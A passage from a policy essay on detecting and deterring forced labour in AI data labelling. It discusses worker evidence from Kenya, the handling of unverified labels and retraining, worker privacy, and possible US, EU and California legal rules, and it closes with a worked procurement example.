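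Such proofs require a lot of computation if they have to cover every step of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a type that requires less, because it proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on examples the auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses this approach. Such a proof could be a good check on a developer's performance claims, but a model can reach the same score whoever labelled its data.

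*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls checks on training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. They are also hollow without credible claims about how the labellers were treated. If the students in Jiuquan had used their own accounts and signed every label, and Baidu had proved exactly which model was trained on those labels, all of the proofs would be valid whether or not the school had threatened to withhold the students' qualifications.

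### Evidence from workers

A student can tell an investigator about a threat that no log records, but only if it is safe to speak. Interviews are therefore of little use in Xinjiang but have produced much better evidence in Kenya.

Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, rates labelling companies out of 10 on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It reassessed Sama, the Nairobi outsourcing firm, using company documents, meetings with managers and confidential interviews with 32 workers. Sama agreed to take part but did not allow site visits or a survey of all its staff, so Fairwork found workers through unions, academics and social media.

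Sama paid above the legal minimum wage and gave workers clear contracts. But some workers said they felt pressured to work unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal, and feared losing their next contract if they complained. Fairwork gave the company 3 points, down from 5 in 2023. The drop does not necessarily mean conditions got worse, because the 2023 score credited promises, while the new one counted only those that had led to real changes. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept 7 of its 24 earlier promises.

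One worker said managers answered requests for better pay or hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." This is evidence of bad management, but also evidence against forced labour, since it suggests that workers could leave. The score alone would not show this, because a company could lose 7 points even if its workers were free to leave. Fairwork also notes that a missing point may mean only that it lacked evidence.

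The sample may also be skewed. People who answer a union's call may have more complaints than their colleagues, and those facing the worst threats may not answer.

In a separate report, Fairwork (2025) rated 16 online work platforms, based partly on survey answers from 776 workers in 100 countries. Appen scored 3, Scale AI's platform Remotasks 2 and Amazon Mechanical Turk 0. For 11 of the platforms, Fairwork recruited workers through the platform itself. This could reach people using rented accounts, but they would have good reason not to admit it. Scale AI told SOMO that the ratings were "overly subjective in key areas". The ratings also cover few companies, and Fairwork had assessed only four of Silva's 30 vendors.

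Workers' organisations can reach people employers would rather keep away from researchers. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which has about 1,100 members, helped run an anonymous survey for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). Women who responded averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month, such as looking for tasks. But the results may not describe Kenyan labellers in general, because only 57 people completed the survey and it took place during mass redundancies after Meta decided to end its contract with Sama.

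Workers can complain more safely if their employer never learns who complained. Sama has its own complaint channels and has promised not to consider complaints when deciding whether to renew contracts, but Fairwork cannot yet tell whether this works. An outside channel run by a union would better protect complainants' identities, though it cannot protect workers' jobs if the client leaves. TriplePundit's *People Are Working in 'Digital Sweatshops' to Train AI* (2025) reports that Meta and other companies moved projects away from Kenyan vendors with unionised workers, and that the vendors then dismissed those workers. If all the workers could lose their jobs because some speak up, a lack of complaints is poor evidence of good conditions.

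### When a tenth of the labels are unverified

Even a careful developer will probably have gaps in its records. Suppose it has a million photographs, each labelled by three people, and unverified subcontractors supply 10 per cent of the 3 million labels, scattered at random. The chance that none of a photograph's three labels comes from an unverified subcontractor is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so about 27 per cent of the photographs carry at least one label from an unverified subcontractor.

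| Unverified labels on a photograph | Photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 729,000 |
| One | 243,000 |
| Two | 27,000 |
| Three | 1,000 |

The 27 per cent figure depends on how the vendor shares out the work. If the subcontractors supply every label on the photographs they are given, their labels appear on 10 per cent of all the photographs. If no photograph gets more than one of their labels, that share rises to 30 per cent.

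An unverified label may have come from a worker who was not coerced. If coerced workers made one in 50 of the unverified labels, about 0.6 per cent of the photographs would carry a label made under coercion. A rule that rejected every photograph with a gap in its records would discard 271,000 photographs, along with 513,000 labels from verified workers.

It would be less wasteful to delete only the 300,000 unverified labels and pay verified workers to replace them. This is practical if each label still has an account number attached. For example, in *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, the researchers found that some of the workers they had hired online were labelling posts without reading them, so they removed those workers' labels and had the posts relabelled. Agreement between labellers rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in another, where 1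 is perfect agreement.

Those researchers could identify the bad workers by their bad answers. But a frightened student may label very accurately, so quality checks would miss forced labour. Relabelling might not change the dataset much either. If the final answer is a majority vote and two verified workers agree, the third label makes no difference. If verified workers agree 90 per cent of the time, then of the 243,000 photographs with an unverified label, that label decided the answer for only about 24,000.

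### A model that has already learned from the labels

Deleting labels from a dataset does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them. Each label slightly adjusted many of the numbers in the model, and later labels adjusted the same numbers again, so the developer cannot simply take out one worker's contribution.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the labels. If the developer first used them in the last 2 per cent of training and kept a copy of the model from just before that, it has to repeat only that part. A record like Liu and Sharma's could then prove that the new run did not use the labels. "Unlearning" methods, which are still being developed, adjust a finished model to reduce the influence of particular data, but it is difficult to confirm that no influence remains.

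Retraining could produce a model made without coerced labour, but it would not pay the students or give them back the months they lost, and the developer might already have earned money from the old model. If a private company or a school was responsible, back pay and an end to the threats would help the students more than deleting their work.

The problem also arises when the model's answers are used to train another model. Suppose a developer uses the first model to label 10 million new photographs and trains a second model on the results. Retraining the first model would not change the second. No coerced worker has seen the new photographs, and an accurate record of the second model's training would show that the students' file was not used. An inspector could find the connection to the students' work only if there were records of which model labelled the new photographs and how that model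 was trained.

Xinjiang silicon left in a furnace becomes more dilute with every refill. The share of coerced work in a model can't be calculated as simply, because each of the 10 million new labels may depend slightly on all of the original ones. If there were no limit on how far back the rule traced, every later model would count as a product of forced labour, however many generations separated it from the students. That would put little extra pressure on the school. But if the rule ignored model-written labels, a developer could train a temporary model on coerced work and keep only the labels it wrote. It therefore makes sense to trace at least one step back when the same developer controls both models.

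### The cost to workers' privacy

The records that would help an inspector could also help an employer or a government find a worker who complained. Companies already ask for a lot of personal information. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 paid tasks advertised on RentAHuman, an online marketplace, and found that 30.9 per cent of listings asked for identity proof and 37.1 per cent for photo proof. The tasks were of many kinds, and the study counted what listings asked for, not what workers sent.

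Workers may not know who receives such information. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes people selling selfies and photographs of their identity documents for data projects whose buyers are often unknown. Stricter identity checks could also create more copies of documents for account sellers to steal.

Requiring proof of when and where people worked can lead to surveillance. Sama stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software in 2023, but a buyer that demanded minute-by-minute evidence of working time could give it a reason to start again. Workers may not freely consent to tracking, just as they may not freely consent to the job. Sama changed a consent form that had implied workers might suffer at work if they refused to share personal data.

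A vendor could reduce the danger by giving each worker a random code and sending the developer only the codes. An independent body could hold the list matching codes to names and open it only for an investigation. But codes do not protect the identities of people in small groups. If three people in one town transcribe Uyghur speech, their working hours may be enough to identify them. In Xinjiang the authorities might demand the list, so it would be safer not to create one there.

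Anonymity also makes evidence harder to check. *Gig2Gether* (2025) describes a tool that lets gig workers pool their data. It was meant to protect workers from retaliation by platforms while ensuring that their contributions were genuine. The researchers checked workers' profiles on video calls, which would take too long for a large group. Data files that drivers had requested from Uber were more reliable because they are hard to fabricate, but a labeller can provide such a file only if the platform offers one.

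### Experts and models as labellers

AFP reports that as models become more capable, developers need labellers with specialised knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and chemistry to judge the models' answers. Mercor, which supplies such workers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to a magazine article excerpted by the research blog beSpacific.

Well-paid experts who can find other work are less likely to be in forced labour. But their pay makes their accounts more attractive to rent, and one of the Kenyans who contacted AlgorithmWatch offered a team for mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts. A high fee paid to an account therefore doesn't show how much the person doing the work received.

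Software is taking over routine labelling such as outlining pedestrians, so a new dataset may have few human labellers or none. Even if its records are complete and every expert who worked on it volunteered, the model that produced the other labels may have been trained on labels made by students who could not refuse.

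## How a presumption for AI labour could be built, and the case against it

The UFLPA already presumes that forced labour went into any Xinjiang material in a chip or server. Extending the presumption to labelled data would take a new law, because the existing ban probably does not cover files. The evidence supports only a narrow law covering labelling that a prison, school or government office assigns to people who may be unable to refuse. Labour law and checks by corporate buyers would suit ordinary outsourced labelling in countries such as Kenya better.

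### Choosing the trigger

A presumption of forced labour is simplest to write into law if it is triggered by region. This works for metal because a smelter cannot move, but a labelling office can move in a day, and a worker in Xinjiang can appear to be online somewhere else. A regional trigger would also cover companies such as Xinjiang Paige, which labels data for Alibaba and may employ only people who applied for their jobs.

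A list of vendors suits data better, because a developer's contracts and payments name a company even when nothing passes through customs. The US government plans to use a similar trigger for chips. From 23 December 2027, a proposed rule would stop federal agencies from buying semiconductor products traceable to three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The underlying law also covers services that use the companies' chips, according to a law firm's alert, *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. Although the rule concerns security rather than labour, it shows that a company list can work without customs checks. Such a list would be easy to evade in labelling, because a vendor needs little more than computers and an office and can soon reopen under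 a new name.

A third option is to base the presumption on how people came to do the work. It would apply if officials had reasonable cause to believe that a prison, school or government office had assigned the work. This comes closest to the reason for having a presumption, which is that whoever assigns the work has power over the worker beyond the job. It would cover the students in Jiuquan, who reportedly had to label data to get their qualifications. It would also cover the Finnish prisoners who seem to have chosen the work, so the presumption would have to be rebuttable.

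Nationality makes sense as a trigger for North Koreans, but using ethnicity as a trigger for Uyghurs would be a mistake. The easiest way for a vendor to comply would be to stop hiring Uyghurs, including those who live freely in Istanbul or Munich.

How often the presumption is wrong depends heavily on how broad its trigger is. Suppose interns do a quarter of China's labelling and half of them could not refuse. A presumption covering all Chinese labelling would be wrong about seven workers in eight. One covering only school placements would be wrong about one in two. That is still a lot, but a vendor could correct many of those mistakes with evidence about a particular school.

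### Who has to prove it, and how convincingly

The vendor knows the most about the workers but also has the most to hide. The developer chose the vendor, set the price and can withhold payment until it receives the records. The seller is the company that a customer can hold to a contract, though it may be a reseller that trained nothing. *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, argues that the companies that gain most from data work are often not legally accountable for its conditions.

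A sensible arrangement would put the burden of proof on the seller and let it demand records from the developer, which would demand them from the vendor. An honest seller could still lose if it couldn't get those records. For example, a small company that adapts a freely downloadable model may have no contract with the developer and no way to make it provide them. The rule would therefore favour large companies that control their own training.

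American federal contractors already certify that they know of no forced labour, but only "to the best of" their knowledge and belief after due diligence. A contractor who had asked only a few questions could honestly sign that. The UFLPA's clear and convincing standard would be too strict, since there is much less evidence of coerced labelling than of coerced cotton-picking or factory work. The ordinary civil standard, under which the seller must show that the workers were more likely than not free to refuse, would be a reasonable compromise.

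### Small shares and compensation

The UFLPA does not exempt goods that contain only a small share of forced labour. Applying this rule to AI models would be unworkable if it meant tracing every label behind every earlier model. But a law could stop the tracing one step back, at any model that wrote labels for the one on sale. It could also treat work that nobody can verify differently from work that the seller has reason to suspect. For example, it might let a developer with 3 million labels leave 5 per cent of them, or 150,000, unverified, but allow none from a school placement that the developer cannot show was voluntary. A dishonest vendor could hide coerced work in the 5 per cent, but the limit would cap how much.

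In 2024, Anti-Slavery International proposed a British ban that could be lifted only if workers received compensation or another remedy, a condition no existing ban imposes. The group also wants officials to consult the workers before acting, and the ban to cover services used to make and deliver a product, such as shipping.

A labelling rule should adopt both ideas about workers. But where the state coerces workers, a payment could expose them or end up with the authorities, so a fund outside the country might have to hold the money until someone could reach them safely.

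### Checkpoints outside customs

Several existing laws reach places that customs officers do not, but none was written with coerced data labelling in mind.

| Checkpoint | Legal basis | What it reaches | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | Anti-trafficking clause in federal contracts | Work done under the contract, including services abroad | The contractor certifies what it knows |
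| US sanctions | Emergency economic powers | Deals with named people and companies | The government justifies the listing; buyers can be liable without knowing |
| US technology controls | A 2019 order under the same powers | Technology and services linked to "foreign adversaries" | The Commerce Department finds a security risk |
| EU conditions of sale | Forced Labour Regulation | Products, perhaps including datasets | The authority proves forced labour |
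| EU due diligence | Corporate sustainability directive | Goods and services of very large companies | The authority shows that the company failed in its duties |
| US civil claims | Federal trafficking law | Companies that benefit from a forced-labour venture | The worker proves the claim |

Public purchasers can weaken or strengthen an import ban. According to Anti-Slavery International, Britain's National Health Service increased its orders from a Malaysian glove maker by 314 per cent during the pandemic, though the United States had banned the company's products over forced labour. All US federal contracts contain the Federal Acquisition Regulation's clause *52.222-50 Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025), which bars forced labour, recruitment fees and the confiscation of passports. It also requires contractors to give investigators reasonable access to their sites and staff abroad.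 If a contractor breaks these rules, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or exclude the company from future ones, and it can be more lenient if the company has compensated the victims.

If more than $700,000 of the work takes place abroad, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.222-56 Certification Regarding Trafficking in Persons Compliance Plan* (2025) also requires the winning bidder to certify before the award that it has a plan to prevent and detect abuse. Off-the-shelf supplies are exempt from this requirement.

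The clause covers services, so it would apply if a federal agency hired a company to label satellite images and the company sent the work to Nairobi. But it bans forced labour only "in the performance of the contract". If an agency bought a chatbot that a developer had trained a year earlier, the ban would not cover the data labelling, because nobody did that work under the agency's contract. This is the biggest gap in the federal rules, and Congress could close it by extending the clause to labelling that the seller or developer had already bought for the product.

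Some details of the proposed chip rule are worth copying. Contractors would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" and either certify that their products contain no banned chips or disclose any that they find, according to JD Supra's *FAR Council Proposes Rule Restricting Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*. If they found banned chips later, they might have to report them within 72 hours, but timely and accurate disclosure would give them some legal protection. Similar protection for data labelling would give AI developers a reason to look for coerced work.

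Sanctions reach further than the import ban. The US Treasury sanctioned the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps in 2020, so an American company may not pay a labelling firm that the Corps owns, even if the labels arrive by email. The law behind these sanctions exempts "information or informational materials", but the Treasury does not apply the exemption to material that did not exist when the parties made the deal. The sanctions would therefore cover a commissioned labelling job but might not cover a ready-made dataset. Sanctions are too blunt for most labelling, because they apply to everything a company does and a buyer cannot lift them by proving that one job was voluntary.

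The Commerce Department can block technology transactions involving companies controlled by China and a few other countries. It has used this power against Russian antivirus software and Chinese software in cars. The department can use it only where there is a risk to national security, so officials would have to present a labour problem as a security risk.

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation bans the sale of products made with forced labour. According to Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines*, the Commission calls this obligation "unconditional and absolute", so a company that made every reasonable check could still break the ban. The Regulation sets fines only for ignoring the resulting decision, not for the breach itself, but that decision binds everyone who sells the product. The EU's AI Act is a more natural place to address the labour behind models that customers use online. It already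 requires makers of high-risk systems to document their labelling procedures where relevant, and legislators could also require them to record who did the labelling and how the vendor recruited those workers.

The EU's due diligence directive clearly covers services. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, notes that it covers a supplier's part in "the development of the product or the service", which fits data labelling well. National authorities will be able to demand information and order companies to fix failures. Johnston gives a turnover threshold of €450 million, but the EU has since raised it to €1.5 billion. At that level, the directive will cover the largest AI companies but miss many of their vendors and smaller rivals. Jones Day expects it to take effect in July 2029.

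An advantage of civil claims is that any money goes to the workers. US trafficking law lets victims sue a company that knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture that it knew, or should have known, used forced labour. The worker has to prove that this is more likely than not. In *Doe v. Apple* (2024), former child miners from the Congo sued Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and others over cobalt, and a federal appeals court held that buying a material through a global supply chain was not taking part in a venture with the mines. A developer that bought labels through two middlemen would rely on that ruling. This defence would be harder for a developer that designed the tasks, set the quotas and monitored the workers' screens.

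### California's attempt

California came closest to adding data labelling to its purchasing rules. Companies that sell the state clothing, equipment or supplies must already certify that they used no forced or prison labour. If a company knew or should have known that its certificate was false, the state can cancel the contract and bar it from bidding for up to 360 days. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2653* (2026) describes a bill that would have extended the certificate to AI products. Contractors would have had to publish a list of their labelling sites and the number of workers at each, and unions or independent non-profits could have investigated complaints.

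The bill went well beyond forced labour, requiring a living wage and defining any work that broke its code of conduct as "sweatshop labor". In April 2026 its author agreed to replace all of this with a nine-member working group to study the issue and report by the end of 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2653* (2026) noted that the state had no explicit minimum labour standard for how the AI it buys is developed. Even the study stalled when another committee held the bill on 14 May, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2653* (2026). A wider bill against forced labour and trafficking in state contracts also stalled in August, according to CalMatters' *AB 1245* (2026).

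Congress has paid more attention to the jobs AI might replace than to the work that goes into building it. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and the labour market in the year to mid-March 2026. They mainly aim to collect data on how AI affects American workers and to train those workers for new jobs. In 2023, though, several members of Congress wrote to nine technology companies about data labellers' working conditions, as Chang reported for the blog OnLabor.

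### Three cases

The four conditions for shifting the burden of proof give quite different results for chip inputs, assigned labelling and ordinary outsourcing.

| Condition | Xinjiang inputs in chips and servers | Labelling assigned by prisons, schools or officials | Outsourced labelling in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion is common | Likely in industries that take transferred workers | Varies greatly; little evidence outside some Chinese schools | Not shown |
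| Inspectors cannot detect it | Yes | Yes in Xinjiang; no in Finland | No |
| The buyer can get evidence more cheaply | Yes, about where materials came from | Yes, about who supplied the workers | Partly |
| An honest supplier can prove its case | Yes, if the material came from elsewhere | Only where workers can speak or reliable records exist | Yes |

The presumption is justified for Xinjiang inputs, and the UFLPA already applies it to them. An importer that cannot prove anything about a smelter's workers can still buy from another smelter.

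Assigned labelling needs more than one rule. In Finland, where researchers can talk to the prisoners, it would be enough for the seller to disclose the arrangement and show that prisoners can decline without punishment. In Xinjiang, workers cannot speak safely, so a full presumption makes sense once there is some sign of state assignment, such as a county's post about sending villagers to a labelling company. A Xinjiang address alone should not trigger the presumption, but it should oblige the seller to explain how the vendor found its staff. Compulsory school placements elsewhere in China fall between these two cases. A presumption there would be easier to rebut than in Xinjiang, because journalists have reached some of the students and a school may have records of what happened to those who refused.

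A presumption is not justified for Kenya. Workers there have told researchers, reporters and courts about unpaid overtime and psychological injury, but the evidence does not suggest that most of them are unable to leave. They would gain more from enforceable limits on hours, proper counselling and the right to hold the foreign client responsible.

Kenya may be moving away from the last of these. A bill before its National Assembly would make outsourcing firms liable for employees' claims, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. But labour leaders say the bill would shield the multinational technology companies behind the work, Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. Unions have also asked the Senate to put workers' rights into a separate AI bill, according to The Standard's opinion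 piece *Kenya's AI Bill must put workers at the centre*.

### Objections

Judy Fudge, writing for openDemocracy, warns that a buyer can respond to an import ban by dropping the supplier, leaving workers without jobs or wages and with no guarantee that the next employer will be better. This is a strong argument against applying a presumption to Kenya. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* reports that people there already worry that stricter liability will drive away foreign clients. The argument is weaker for students who label data only because they need to graduate, since they lose little if the placement ends and the school lets them qualify another way. However, a Uyghur who freely took a labelling job in Xinjiang could lose it because nobody could verify that he was free to refuse.

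Secrecy could also make the presumption impossible to rebut. Where developers choose secrecy, as Amazon, Google and Meta have by refusing to name their labelling services, an independent examiner could read the contracts without showing them to competitors. Chinese law is a harder problem because it may bar a vendor from answering questions. The presumption would then work as a ban, as it often does for Xinjiang goods. A ban is easier to accept for labels than for metal, because a developer can have someone else relabel the same photographs. For older models the records may never have existed, so a law should cover only labels bought after it takes effect.

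Fudge's other main objection is that these bans serve trade policy. She notes that competitors lodged some of the complaints behind CBP's orders, and that none of the orders had targeted a large US brand or retailer. A data-labelling law could easily serve trade policy too. A government that already lists Chinese chip makers for security reasons would be tempted to add Chinese AI companies to a labour list on weak evidence.

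The government should apply the same trigger to Finland, China and the United States, publish the evidence for each listing, and have officials with no role in trade policy make the decisions. These safeguards would make abuse more visible but would not prevent it, because officials would still choose which vendors to investigate.

The United States is in a weak position to object to compulsory prison work elsewhere. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime", and federal agencies buy goods from a government corporation that employs prisoners. California's purchasing rules reject prison labour, yet its voters voted in 2024 against banning involuntary servitude in the state's own prisons. Labelling under threat in China is still unacceptable, but a rule that exempted American prisons would be unfair and might break world trade rules. American prisons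 that label data, like Finnish ones, should have to show that prisoners can refuse the work.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is so little evidence. No public report documents transferred workers or detainees labelling data, and the largest school case rests on one intern's complaint. This lack of evidence rules out a presumption based on region or industry, but it is a weaker argument against a presumption that applies only after officials find reasonable cause to believe that an authority assigned the work. The wider duty to disclose vendors would produce evidence that researchers now lack. If five years of disclosures revealed hardly any assigned labelling, legislators should drop the presumption.

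### A worked example for a public purchaser

Suppose a state transport department wants to spend $2 million on cameras that detect pedestrians at crossings, and its purchasing law contains the narrow presumption. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Notice.** The tender documents explain that the presumption covers labels from workers whom a prison, school or government office appears to have assigned. No more than 5 per cent of the labels may be unverified.

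2. **Disclosure.** Each bidder makes a reasonable inquiry and lists its labelling vendors, their subcontractors, the places of work and whoever recruited the workers. One bidder reports 3 million labels. A Nairobi firm made 2.46 million of them and a Chinese vendor 480,000. The other 60,000 came from a subcontractor that the bidder cannot trace.

3. **Trigger.** The disclosure shows that 25 students from one vocational school made all of the Chinese vendor's labels in two months. The department sends the bidder a written notice with this evidence and gives it 60 days to reply. The Nairobi labels get an ordinary check of contracts, pay and complaints. The untraced labels are 2 per cent of the total, which is under the limit.

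4. **Reply.** The bidder can show that the school did not assign the work, or that the students could refuse it. Good evidence would include records of students who turned the placement down and still graduated, or private interviews. An independent examiner reads anything confidential.

5. **Finding.** The school sends a signed statement that everyone volunteered, but no graduation records, and it does not allow interviews. A school that threatened its students could have signed the same statement. The bidder has not shown that the students were more likely than not free to refuse, so the presumption stands.

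6. **Correction.** The department lets the bidder replace the labels and compensate the students. At 60 labels an hour, relabelling takes 8,000 hours and costs $24,000 at $3 an hour. The students received $1 an hour, so paying them the $2 difference costs another $16,000. The two together come to 2 per cent of the contract, though retraining the model could cost much more. The money goes to the students through an organisation independent of the school, or into a trust if the school blocks it.

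7. **Decision.** The examiner confirms that the bidder retrained the model without the students' labels and made the payments. The department can then award the contract, and it publishes its reasons. If the bidder refuses to make the correction, the department rejects the bid, and the bidder can challenge that in court.

If the school were in Xinjiang, the examiner would give no weight to interviews there, and replacing the labels would be the only realistic way to win the contract. In either location, the procedure depends on the bidder disclosing the school. A bidder that left it out could lose the contract and be barred from future ones, but the department would probably find out only if a student, an employee or a rival company reported it.
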